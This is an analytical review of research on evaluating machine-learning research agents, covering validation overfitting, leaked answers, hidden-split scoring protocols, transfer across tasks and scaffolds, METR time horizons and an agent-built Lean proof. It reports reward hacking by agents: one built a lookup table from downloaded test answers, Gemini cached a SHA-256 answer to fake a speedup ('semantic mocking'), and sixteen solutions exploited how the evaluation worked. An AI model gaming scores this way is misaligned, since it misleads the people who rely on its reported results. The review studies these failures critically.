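Bugs like this can make a longer search do worse, which luck alone normally doesn't do. If every score is equally noisy, trying more candidates still tends to improve the choice, though by less and less. Suppose one script in 200 contains a bug that reports a perfect score. The chance of having generated at least one such script is about 10% after 20 scripts and 63% after 200. The agent then submits a buggy script because of its perfect score, though its real quality is roughly average. Luck may therefore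 explain test results that level off, but a decline points to bugs, leaks, incomparable splits or fitting.

Experimenters can leak the expected answers to an agent. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two coding agents improved a program that processes recordings of Quran recitation. A report on the program's failures included the expected answers, so the experimenters removed them for their second study. They also fixed a split of 151 training and 107 test cases, told the agents that a hidden set existed, and scored the final programs themselves. Without such a split, they could not have distinguished a better algorithm from one that had memorised the evaluation set.

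A leak can also inflate the test score, in which case the generalisation gap doesn't reveal the problem. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports that the files MLE-bench gives to agents contained test answers for three of its contests. One of these contests asks for the outlines of structures in kidney images, and those outlines were in the test folder. An agent that used them would do well on both validation and test data but fail on images of new kidneys.

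Hiding the answers doesn't help if the agent can find them elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks from AIRS-Bench, where it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems with five of those 11 results. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published best of 0.78.

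### What a perfect final choice would have gained

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how much worse agents perform because they rely on validation scores. They built agents in the AIRA-dojo framework and ran them on 22 of the easier MLE-bench contests, mainly with the model DeepSeek R1. The agents scored their solutions by five-fold cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeated this until each part had been used for testing, and averaged the results.

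The researchers compared three arrangements. In the normal one, the agent used validation scores both to guide its search and to choose its submission. In the second, the agent searched in the same way, but the researchers chose the submission by its test score. In the third, test scores guided both the search and the choice of submission. The last two arrangements aren't possible in practice, but they show where the agent loses performance.

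Choosing the submission by test score would have raised the share of attempts that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. The introduction and conclusion give that range, but the detailed results section gives 9 to 11.6 points. Using test scores throughout would have raised that share by 9.4 to 16.6 points.

For the two less greedy agents, which sometimes explored solutions other than the current best or combined two solutions, changing only the final choice of which solution to submit recovered the entire loss. Misleading scores apparently did little harm to their searches but led them to submit the wrong solution. For the greedy agents, the final choice accounted for more than 60% of the loss.

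Toledo and colleagues call this "systematic overfitting", but their comparison can't distinguish overfitting from the other causes. It also overstates what a better method of choosing could achieve, because choosing by test score picks solutions that were lucky on the test data. If a medal required a test score of 0.82, an agent that picked one of the 100 equally good models at random would win a medal about 6% of the time. If the errors in the test scores were independent, choosing the model with the highest test score would almost always win one. The medal rate would rise by more than 90 percentage points even though all the models were equally good.

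The same study found that AIDE's validation results kept improving over 24 hours while its test results levelled off and then dipped slightly. The validation improvement means little by itself, since the score cannot fall if the agent always keeps its best one, so the dip in test results is more informative. In runs of up to 90 hours, the agent using Monte Carlo tree search, one of the less greedy methods, began to do worse after about 50 hours. A greedy agent with improved prompts reached a medal rate of about 53%, six points above the best 24-hour result, and then also declined.

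Unreliable scores can also distort comparisons between agents. With AIDE's original prompts, more sophisticated search methods did no better than greedy search, and Toledo and colleagues concluded that the prompts were limiting the agents. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom worked on both studies, later wrote that noise in the scores confounds this finding. More reliable scoring may not change the result much, however, since *FML-bench* (2026) also finds that a simple greedy search nearly matches the best tree search.

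### AIRA2 takes scoring away from the agent

AIRA2 came from the same research group and was designed to fix these problems. Before a run starts, the scaffold divides the labelled training data at random into three parts:

- 80% for training, which the agent can read in full
- 10% for guiding the search, with the labels hidden from the agent
- 10% for choosing the final submission, which the search never uses

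A separate program computes every score, and the agent sees only its score on the search data. All runs use the same split.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the protocol with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 MLE-bench contests, running each contest three times with eight graphics processors per run. The table shows the agent's average percentile rank on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place.

| Time | With the protocol | Without it | Difference |
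|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's text puts the protocol's benefit at 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, but its results table gives the larger differences shown here. The paper does not explain the mismatch, which matters little because the averages have standard errors of about four points and the benefit is large either way. Both sets of figures may understate the benefit, since the agent gave up a fifth of its training data and never retrained on the full set.

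The difference was already 16.5 points after three hours. If the main problem had been gradual overfitting to the validation set, the protocol should have helped little at first and much more later. Such a large early benefit is more consistent with bad splits and scoring bugs, which can mislead an agent from its first few attempts.

The table also shows little sign of the decline after an early peak that the researchers describe and set out to explain. Without the protocol, results mostly stalled between 24 and 72 hours: the average percentile fell by only half a point, well within the margin of error, and the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%.

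### Does that rule out memorisation?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues' main evidence for noise over memorisation is that test results kept improving when they chose the submission by its score on the 10% of data that guided the search. If the agent had been overfitting to that data, the test results should have kept getting worse. They were also almost as good as when the researchers chose by the untouched 10%.

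This is good evidence that AIRA2 did not overfit much within 72 hours, though the researchers don't rule out overfitting with more computing power. It is weaker evidence about the older agents, because the protocol fixed the split, hid the labels, moved the scoring outside the agent and separated the final choice from the search, all at once. The researchers tested only the last change by itself, and it made little difference, so the benefit could have come from any of the other three.

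Of the new protocol's changes, hiding the labels is the hardest to interpret, because it also prevents memorisation. An agent that has the validation labels can train on them, deliberately or by accident. If some of the older agents did this, the new protocol would have stopped it and improved the results in the same way. The experiment therefore can't rule out earlier memorisation. A steady rise in test results doesn't rule out overfitting either, since real progress may have outweighed it.

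A fixed split can also be consistently wrong. AIRA2 splits the data at random, which would have inflated every solution's score in the hospital project. Someone still has to know to split that data by patient. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that preparing the splits takes some human work, though they expect agents to be able to do it eventually.

### Smaller gaps in newer agents

Brilliantov and colleagues at Apple and EPFL measured how much agents using GLM 5.2, a 2026 model, lose by failing to choose their best submission. The agents worked on 29 MLE-bench contests for 24 hours. The gap here is the difference in percentile rank between the submission with the best test score and the one the agent would have chosen.

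| How the agent searched | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Each attempt built on the latest one | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Each attempt built on the best so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| A mixture of the best and the least explored | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The best solution from independent attempts was about as good as the best from the continuous session, but the agent was much worse at recognising it. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that this is because the agent designs a new validation split in each independent attempt, whereas in one long session it can score everything on the same validation data. If they are right, the gap should grow with the number of different validation methods and not with the number of submissions.

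A further test gives the hypothesis mixed support. In 12-hour runs, independent attempts had a gap of 5.4 points. When the researchers gave every attempt the same hidden validation split, the gap was 4.5 points, but the intervals around the two figures overlap widely. Starting all the attempts from one shared baseline program, which had its own validation code, reduced the gap to 2.0 points.

If differing splits were the main cause, the hidden split should have worked about as well as the shared baseline. The shared baseline may instead have made the solutions more alike, so that choosing the wrong one lowered the score less. Consistent with this, the best available solution's score fell from 68.0 to 63.3. The submission the agent chose was no better, at 61.2 compared with 62.6, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement.

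The hidden split also did not improve the final submissions in this test, although AIRA2 had gained about 15 points from its protocol. The model was newer and may have made fewer scoring errors. The attempts were also independent, so a bad score could affect the final choice but not misdirect later attempts, as it can in AIRA2's search. The hidden split also left less data for training. The intervals are too wide to distinguish between these explanations.

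### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) argue in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that an agent's winning strategy probably isn't overfitted if it can be described in a few words and a second agent, which has never seen the validation set, can use those words to get the same result. An overfitted solution depends on details of its validation set, and a very short description can't hold many of them.

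Each of their tests uses three copies of Claude Opus. The first, the explorer, improves a model over many attempts and receives a validation score each time. The second, the compressor, reads the explorer's records and writes a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. The third, the reproducer, gets this prompt and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. One prompt, from the task of judging whether a film review is positive, only names a public language model and gives a few training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size.

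The mathematics resembles the calculation for the best of 100 models. Suppose there are M possible descriptions, all fixed before anyone looks at the n validation examples, and each leads to one model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between validation and true error (on a scale from 0 to 1) is then no larger than the following, for every one of those models:

√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

The bound depends on the logarithm of M, so even a large number of possible descriptions has a limited effect on it. But M is enormous for prompts of 32 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the formula allows a gap of about 20 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, since it counts even meaningless strings of tokens as possible strategies. The bound also applies only to the reproducer's model,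 not the explorer's.

Restricting what the explorer learns gives a much tighter bound. After each attempt, the explorer learns only whether the new model beat the previous best, which is one bit of feedback. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, the first of which is automatic, roughly 14 million patterns of feedback can lead to the seventh improvement. For 5,000 examples, this limits the gap to 4.7 points at the seventh improvement and 2.4 at the first. A sharper version of the formula for classification tasks gave limits of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps were between 0.0 and 1.9.

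On all eight datasets, which covered tables, images and text, explorers given one-bit feedback did at least as well on unseen data as explorers given full scores.

Bertran and colleagues also tested 32-token prompts at 41 points where an explorer had reached a new best score. The reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score at 38 of them. Reproducers with an empty prompt only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts carried useful information.

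But a 5% tolerance is too loose to detect mild overfitting. In the example with 100 equal models, the drop from 0.83 to 0.80 is less than 4% of the score, so it would pass. More direct evidence comes from the explorers' own scores, which stayed close to their results on unseen data throughout on all eight datasets.

To check that the method can detect overfitting, the researchers deliberately induced it. They let the explorers read the validation examples, told them to maximise the validation score above all else, and made some of the validation sets smaller or noisier. The explorers then trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 points, their validation results were more than 10% better than their results on unseen data. In all 38 cases, reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer, so the method caught every case of severe overfitting. They also failed at 6 of the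 other 64 points, a false alarm rate of about 9%.

Training on the answers is an extreme form of overfitting, so the result is weak evidence about whether short prompts would reveal a gap of two or three points. The method also depends on Claude not having memorised parts of these mostly public datasets during its own training.

Still, the study agrees with AIRA2 that agents can make many attempts without overfitting much when the validation data is fixed and hidden and somebody else computes the scores. The study's validation sets had at least 5,000 examples. The agent that overfitted in *cua-speedrun* had results from only six models, which is too little data for either the formula or common sense to offer much protection against overfitting.

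### An experiment that would separate the causes

A researcher could introduce the parts of AIRA2's protocol one at a time, keeping the model, the contests and the computing budget the same:

| Validation split | Labels | Who computes the score | What this step removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent each time | Visible | The agent | Nothing; this is the older arrangement |
| Fixed | Visible | The agent | Changing splits |
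| Fixed | Visible | A separate program | Bugs in the agent's scoring code |
| Fixed | Hidden | A separate program | Training on the validation answers |
| Replaced with new data at intervals | Hidden | A separate program | Fitting through repeated scores |

If most of the improvement came when the split became fixed or the scoring moved outside, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' conclusion would be right. If it came when the labels were removed, the older agents had been using the answers. The last row needs extra data because every remaining solution must be rescored on each new set.

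Choosing on noise can happen in every row, so it needs a separate check. The researcher would score each new solution on a second set that the search never uses. If the search is fitting its validation data, the average new solution will score better on that data than on the second set, and the gap will grow as the search continues. If the agent is only choosing on noise, the average gap will stay near zero, and only the winners' validation scores will be inflated. AIRA2's scaffold already scores every solution on all three of its held-out sets, so its developers could make this comparison without new runs.

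At AIRA2's scale of 30 contests, with three 72-hour runs per contest on eight processors, each row of the full experiment would take 51,840 processor-hours. But most of the protocol's benefit had appeared within three hours, and runs of that length would take 2,160 processor-hours per row. Three-hour runs could therefore test the split, the scoring and the hidden labels, with more than three repeats to reduce the uncertainty. Only the test for fitting through repeated scores would need 72-hour runs.

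## Do results carry over to other tasks, models and scaffolds?

With a fixed, hidden split, the hospital group could trust its agent's score on new patients of the same kind. It would still know little about how the agent would do on a different task, with a different model, or after a scaffold update. Agents have done much worse on tasks unlike Kaggle contests. Advice saved from one task helps some models and may harm others. Model rankings have been more stable, at least among scaffolds that work in similar ways.

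### AIDE and OpenHands outside Kaggle

Two benchmarks from 2025 tested AIDE and OpenHands on tasks other than contests. The models used are now old, so the scores are out of date, but some of the faults were in the scaffolds.

*ML-Dev-Bench* (Padigela, Shah and Juyal, 2025) tested agents on 30 everyday machine learning tasks, such as preparing a dataset, debugging a training script or adding a method to an existing codebase. It paired the scaffolds with different models. ReAct, one of the scaffolds in the table, is a simple loop with a few tools.

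| Scaffold | Model | Tasks solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 |
| ReAct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 5 |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 5 |

OpenHands solved three times as many tasks as AIDE, but the two never ran on the same model, so this difference can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. Scaffolds that shared a model finished within one task of each other, while OpenHands solved ten fewer tasks when its model was changed. No agent solved any of the six tasks that required producing a more accurate model, even though AIDE was built for that work.

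ReAct with Claude correctly set up a dataset of mislabelled images when that was the whole task, but the same scaffold and model failed at the same operation inside a longer training task. This single example suggests that passing a test of one skill doesn't guarantee that an agent can use that skill in a larger project.

*TimeSeriesGym* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on data recorded over time, such as heart traces and sales figures. Its challenges include 12 Kaggle contests and 14 new tasks, many of which require the agent to work with a published research codebase. AIDE with GPT-4.1 produced at least one valid result on all 12 contests but on only 5 of the 14 new tasks, according to the detailed results. The paper's text reports fewer failures. Even the valid results were often poor. In a contest to detect gravitational waves, AIDE's best score was 0.51 on a scale where guessing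 gets 0.50.

The agents had only four hours and 50 steps per challenge, which may have hurt them more on large codebases. But on a subset of six challenges, tripling both limits did not raise the share of valid submissions.

Cai and colleagues also ran AIDE and OpenHands with the same model on those six challenges, three times each. AIDE made a valid submission in 12 of its 18 runs and OpenHands in 8. This agrees with the older MLE-bench comparison, though the difference is only four runs.

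In one failed task, OpenHands had to use a forecasting model called MOMENT and needed to know how to import it. The instructions were in the project's README, but the agent looked for them in a source file, paging through it 60 lines at a time.

The other failure came from how AIDE runs code. Python programmers often put a program's main work in a block that runs only when someone launches the file directly. AIDE executes the text of the script inside its own process, so Python skips that block without an error. A language model then judges the run from the code and output, and it may accept the run even though the main work was skipped. Further debugging wouldn't help if the agent doesn't detect the failure. A better model might learn to avoid this kind of block, but the simplest fix is to correct the scaffold.

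### What AutoMind gains from its library

AutoMind beat AIDE on 15 MLE-bench contests, but most of its advantage seems to come from its library of papers and competitors' advice. When Luo and colleagues removed the library but kept the written plans and substeps, AutoMind's average win rate with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.41 to 0.33, below AIDE's 0.36.

Luo and colleagues describe the version without the library as still ahead of AIDE. That is true of the best of three runs, where it scored 0.52 against AIDE's 0.48, but its average was lower than AIDE's, mainly because of the medium-difficulty contests. Someone who runs the agent once should expect the average, and only a grader with the test scores could reliably pick the best of several runs.

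They also tested the agents on two contests from 2024. One was about errors in academic author records and used a measure on which guessing scores 0.50. The other was about predicting which molecules bind to certain proteins.

| Agent | Model | Author records | Molecule binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| AutoMind without library | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| AutoMind | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
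| AIDE | o3-mini | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| AutoMind | o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The results on author records are all close to what guessing would give, so they are little help in judging which agent is better. The molecule contest is more informative. AutoMind found two papers on how drugs bind to proteins and based its neural network on them. Without the library, it used a much simpler network. AIDE used a standard method based on decision trees.

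Borrowed expertise can carry over to a new contest if somebody has written about a similar problem. The hospital project would probably benefit from such a library because many people have built models from patient records. A laboratory with a new kind of instrument might find nothing relevant, and AutoMind could then do no better than AIDE. The evidence is thin because it comes from three runs per contest, and Luo and colleagues tested only one of the models without the library.

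### Does tree search keep its advantage?

AIDE and AutoMind both search a tree of solutions. *FML-bench* tested whether this helps on research tasks by comparing six agents on 18 tasks, such as making predictions fairer, protecting private training data, and learning new categories without forgetting old ones. Each agent used GPT-5.4 and ran each task three times, with 100 experiments per run. The researchers replaced the agents' own code editors with a shared one, so the agents differed mainly in how they chose what to try next.

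For most tasks, the score is the improvement as a share of the whole scale:

improvement = (test score − baseline score) / (best possible score − worst possible score)

| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal of results | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the validation score improves | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree of solutions, usually improving the best | 0.178 |
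| OpenEvolve | Evolving populations of programs | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v1 | A separate chain of experiments for each idea | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

AI Scientist v2, the best tree search, is practically tied with Autoresearch, which doesn't use tree search. AI Scientist v2 did better on eight tasks, Autoresearch did better on nine, and they drew on one, so the tie isn't due to any single task.

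The low rank of AIRA, the agent from the study by Toledo and colleagues, depends heavily on a few tasks. Two of the 18, on privacy and continual learning, account for about two thirds of its distance from the leader. But AIRA also won the fewest head-to-head comparisons against other agents, which poor results on two tasks can't explain.

The researchers suggest that the best method depends on how often small changes help. They split the tasks in half by how quickly the agents' changes had produced gains. With a seventh agent included, Autoresearch came first on the half where gains were common and sixth on the half where they were rare. This makes sense because Autoresearch, like AIDE, can miss improvements that appear only after several changes.

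However, the researchers sorted the tasks using the agents' own results, so part of the pattern may be circular. The seventh agent, which starts greedily and switches to several branches when progress stalls, reached the highest average, 0.208. But the researchers designed it after studying these 18 tasks, and one of its settings uses measurements from the earlier runs on each task. It still needs to be tested on tasks that weren't used to design it.

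Removing the editors makes the comparison fairer, but an agent whose strength is careful editing would lose that advantage. The results therefore apply to the search methods and not to the complete products.

### Scoring the work along the way

Two agents can reach the same final score in different ways, so they may need different changes to do better elsewhere. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks, 756 runs in total. The tasks involved developing models, speeding up software, solving puzzles and writing code for graphics processors. Each task began with a working but deliberately weak program, which the agent had 2 to 12 hours to improve. In the main comparison, all the models used Claude Code as their scaffold.

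Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739 out of 1, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest, 0.502. The gap between the strongest and weakest models shrank from 0.237 to 0.122 when only the best of three runs was counted. The weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less consistently.

Li and colleagues then calculated three process scores from the versions that each agent saved during its run:

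- **Solution framing** measures how soon the agent finds a good solution. It takes the best score so far at each of the first 20 versions, averages it separately over versions 1–5, 6–10 and 11–20, and then averages the three results.
- **Execution** measures how often a new version runs and gives correct output. A version that works earns full credit if there were no failed builds on the way, 0.85 after one failure, and no less than 0.5 after many.
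- **Feedback control** measures whether the agent keeps its best work and recovers when a change makes things worse.

The last score has two parts:

retention = final score / best score during the run

recovery = share of the lost score regained / number of versions this took

Suppose an agent's versions score 0.80, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65, and it submits the last one. Retention is 0.65/0.80, or 0.81. The agent lost 0.30 and regained 0.15 over two versions, so recovery is 0.5/2, or 0.25. Feedback control is the average of the two, 0.53. (Recovery also falls if the agent tests many extra candidates between versions.)

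In model development, execution averaged 0.985, the highest of any task type, but feedback control averaged 0.743, the lowest. Agents could nearly always produce a program that ran, but they had trouble keeping the improvements they made. In code for graphics processors, by contrast, feedback control was 0.924 and solution framing was only 0.370.

Some of the weakness in model development may come from noisy scores. In one of these tasks, the agent trains a model to answer maths questions about images. The quick check uses 20 questions, so at 50% accuracy the standard error is about 11 percentage points. An agent could easily drop its best version after an unlucky check, and the formula would count this as poor control.

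An agent that does little can also score well under this formula, because feedback control is calculated from retention alone if no version is worse than the one before. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.920, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.858, but it averaged only 2.5 scored versions per run, compared with GPT-5.5's 10.1. Gemini also recovered less well than GPT-5.5 after setbacks. Li and colleagues rightly advise against reading the score by itself.

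### What earlier experience is worth

Li and colleagues also tested how much an agent gains from what it learned earlier in the same run. Around the midpoint, they gave a fresh agent a copy of the program without the conversation, notes or code comments. They then compared its next version of the program with the original agent's.

Experience helped six of the seven models, by 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 and up to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. For example, GPT-5.5 had learned that one way of sorting numbers was slow, but the fresh agent went straight to it. DeepSeek, however, had tried a strong algorithm once, found it slow and given up on it. The fresh agent tried the same algorithm, got it right and overtook the experienced one. The test covers only one new version, so it doesn't show how quickly a fresh agent would catch up.

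In a test of transfer between tasks, each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on one task of each type. It then used the file on other tasks of that type, 19 in all, with three runs of each. DeepSeek's average rose by 0.093 and GPT-5.5's by 0.063. Opus's hardly changed, while Gemini's fell by 0.017 and LongCat's by 0.021.

The two falls are small enough to be chance. Judging by the spread between each model's average and best runs, chance alone would typically move Gemini's average by about 0.02. DeepSeek's gain is harder to attribute to chance, and it probably came from simple precautions that prevented scores of zero. Its lessons stressed checking the rules, testing the result and undoing bad changes. Of its 57 runs without these lessons, 13 scored zero, while none did with them. Raising those 13 scores to an average of about 0.41 would account for the entire gain.

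### How a saved lesson can mislead

A lesson records what worked but may leave out the conditions that made it work. On one task, Opus learned to store results for reuse. It then spent six rounds applying this to a program that measures how different two pieces of text are. Nearly all the inputs were new, so looking up stored results only slowed the program down.

The hospital agent's lesson could fail in the same way. "Split by patient" is right when the final test contains new patients. But if the hospital later wants to forecast next year's visits by its current patients, the agent should train on earlier years and validate on later ones. Splitting by patient would instead measure how well the model predicts visits by patients it hasn't seen. A better lesson would be to make the validation data differ from the training data in the same way that the final test data does.

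Lessons can also spread bad habits. Gemini picked up a trick from one task that it called "semantic mocking". On a task to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation for fingerprinting data, it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. Its best score on that task rose by 0.620, although the calculation was no faster. Averaged over 19 tasks, that gain adds about 0.033, which is more than the 0.003 rise in Gemini's average best score.

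The form of the experience mattered too. For the three models tested, written lessons raised the average by 0.035, while access to the entire folder from the earlier task lowered it by 0.007. GLM-5.2 and LongCat each did better with their own lessons than with the other's. GLM-5.2 gained 0.040 from its own lessons but lost 0.012 with LongCat's. This comparison covered just two models, so it is only a reason to test shared lessons before relying on them.

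### Changing the scaffold

Li and colleagues tested three models, each in Claude Code, its maker's own scaffold and the open-source OpenCode. For Opus, the first two are the same. The models ranked in the same order throughout, and no model's best-of-three score varied by more than 0.035 between scaffolds. One might have expected models to do worse outside their makers' scaffolds, because some companies train a model to work with their own.

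Average scores changed somewhat more. Kimi-K2.7-Code scored 0.055 higher in its own scaffold than in Claude Code, and 0.046 higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code. OpenCode helped almost as much, so a special fit between Kimi and its own scaffold can't explain most of the gain.

Results varied more by type of task than these averages show. In its own scaffold, GPT-5.5 did better on software speed, but its average on code for graphics processors fell from 0.493 to 0.394. That drop is uncertain because there were only four such tasks. All three scaffolds are general-purpose coding tools, so we can't tell from the stable ranking what would happen in a scaffold as different as AIDE.

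Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 improve a scaffold automatically, using LongCat on three software-speed tasks. The new rules were to find out what the grader rewards, to try a bigger change when progress stalls, and to restore the best version before finishing. The average rose by 0.12 on those three tasks, by 0.06 on other software-speed tasks, and by 0.03 when GPT-5.5 used the new scaffold on that type of task. There was no clear gain on unrelated types of task, although the rules seem general enough to help there too.

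Even a single scaffold can change quickly between releases. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a programming scaffold, with the same model. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice. The share solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend, while the tokens used per task rose by more than 70% between the earliest and latest releases.

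Some of the 35 releases probably did differ in quality, but any one rise or fall in score is weak evidence of a real change. Ben Sghaier and colleagues treat the changes as real because repeated runs agreed on 87.7% of tasks. But with disagreement on the other 12.3%, 35 equally good releases would typically show a gap of about 10 points between the best and worst by luck alone. The observed gap was 16 points.

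The rise in token use is clearer. From one release to the next, it jumped by 52% while the solve rate stayed at 26%. The new release had changed the search tools and the way the model received their output, and it passed all the project's automated tests. Newer releases may do better with newer models, which this experiment couldn't show. A ten-minute limit per task may also have penalised releases that took more steps. Still, anyone comparing two models should record the exact scaffold version, because the effect of an update could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

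### Had the models seen the tasks before?

High scores on an old benchmark may not carry over because the model saw the tasks, or even their solutions, during training. This is called contamination. Luo and colleagues point out that most MLE-bench contests date from before 2023, and some from 2018 or earlier.

The two 2024 contests were meant to reduce this problem, but they don't remove it. Luo and colleagues used a version of DeepSeek-V3 that came out in March 2025, after both contests had ended. They also scored the new contests on different scales from the old ones, so the scores can't show whether the agents did worse on newer material.

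Cai and colleagues measured GPT-4.1's familiarity with their challenges and found no significant difference from its familiarity with MLE-bench. They find this reassuring because the MLE-bench researchers had found no systematic effect of familiarity on results. But it shows only that the two benchmarks are about equally familiar, and both could be contaminated. Cai and colleagues also argue that the agents' poor scores make memorised solutions unlikely. This is weak evidence, because an agent may recall a winning idea and still fail to get the code running.

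A better test would run the same agent on contests held before and after the model's training cutoff, and compare its rank among the human entrants in the two groups. The contests would need to be similar in type and difficulty.

Contamination is less of a concern when the systems being compared use the same model. All six *FML-bench* agents used GPT-5.4, and all 35 releases of Qwen Code also shared one model. Memorised material could raise all the scores, but it can't easily explain why one search method or release does better than another.

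Whether results carry over also depends on what the model remembers. A model can apply a remembered technique to a new problem, but a memorised answer to an old contest is useless elsewhere. Li and colleagues examined the best solution from each model on each task, 252 in all. The largest group, 111, combined several established techniques. Another 16 exploited the way the evaluation worked, and only three used a new approach. These findings suggest that agents' success should carry over best to problems that existing techniques can solve, and that the 16 shortcuts should not carry over at all.

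## Do the failures fade as models improve?

Many of the failures described so far appeared in experiments on models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may no longer have some of them. Agents now succeed at far longer tasks when a program can check the work. They have improved less evenly at writing maintainable code, judging their own work, and reporting what went wrong.

### What a time horizon measures

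METR's main measure of progress is the time horizon, which counts human working time, not the time the agent spends. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success.

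In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Those two points alone imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months, but the comparison is rough because they come from different sets of tasks.

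A model with a 27-hour horizon can still fail often on an ordinary day's work. If b is 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of 6.75 hours and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. At the current pace, the model's successors would take about two years to reach 99% on 27-hour tasks. This projection assumes that the curve keeps its shape, and it applies the formula to success rates well above those that METR can measure precisely.

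### How reliable are the estimates?

The estimates became less certain as models began to solve nearly all of METR's older tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that guess was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January guess, though again on different tasks.

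METR's estimates also depend on its methods. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too high or too low by the same factor, and that factor was as large as the usual difference between two people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time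 itself could also be wrong if METR had stronger programmers attempt the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models were already past that range by then.

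Longer horizons are good evidence that losing track causes agents to fail less often than it did. An agent that regularly contradicted its early decisions would struggle to finish a task that takes a person three working days. Longer horizons are much weaker evidence that agents' code has become less fragile, because a program can produce the right answer to a checkable task and still be hard to extend.

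### How agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

The clearest example of agents keeping a very long project on course is their work on Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a version of it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The job took 11 days, about 6 billion tokens of output and 13 million lines of code. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

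The first attempts failed because the agents lost track. According to Anthropic, they had some early success but soon lost sight of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after a change of scaffold, to one based on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps the state of a project outside the agents' contexts. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind the platform, describes its central idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. The work went roughly like this:

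1. The final theorem sits at the top of the tree.
2. Any agent can split a statement into smaller statements that together would imply it.
3. Other agents usually check that each new statement is true as written.
4. An agent asks which unproved statements are ready, picks one, and writes a proof in a separate file.
5. Lean checks that proof, taking the smaller statements below it for granted.
6. When everything below a statement has a proof, the platform marks that statement as proved too.

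An agent therefore needs only the statement it is working on and the ones that statement relies on. The finished tree has 29,511 theorems, with about 440 lines of code for each. Every statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for existing results.

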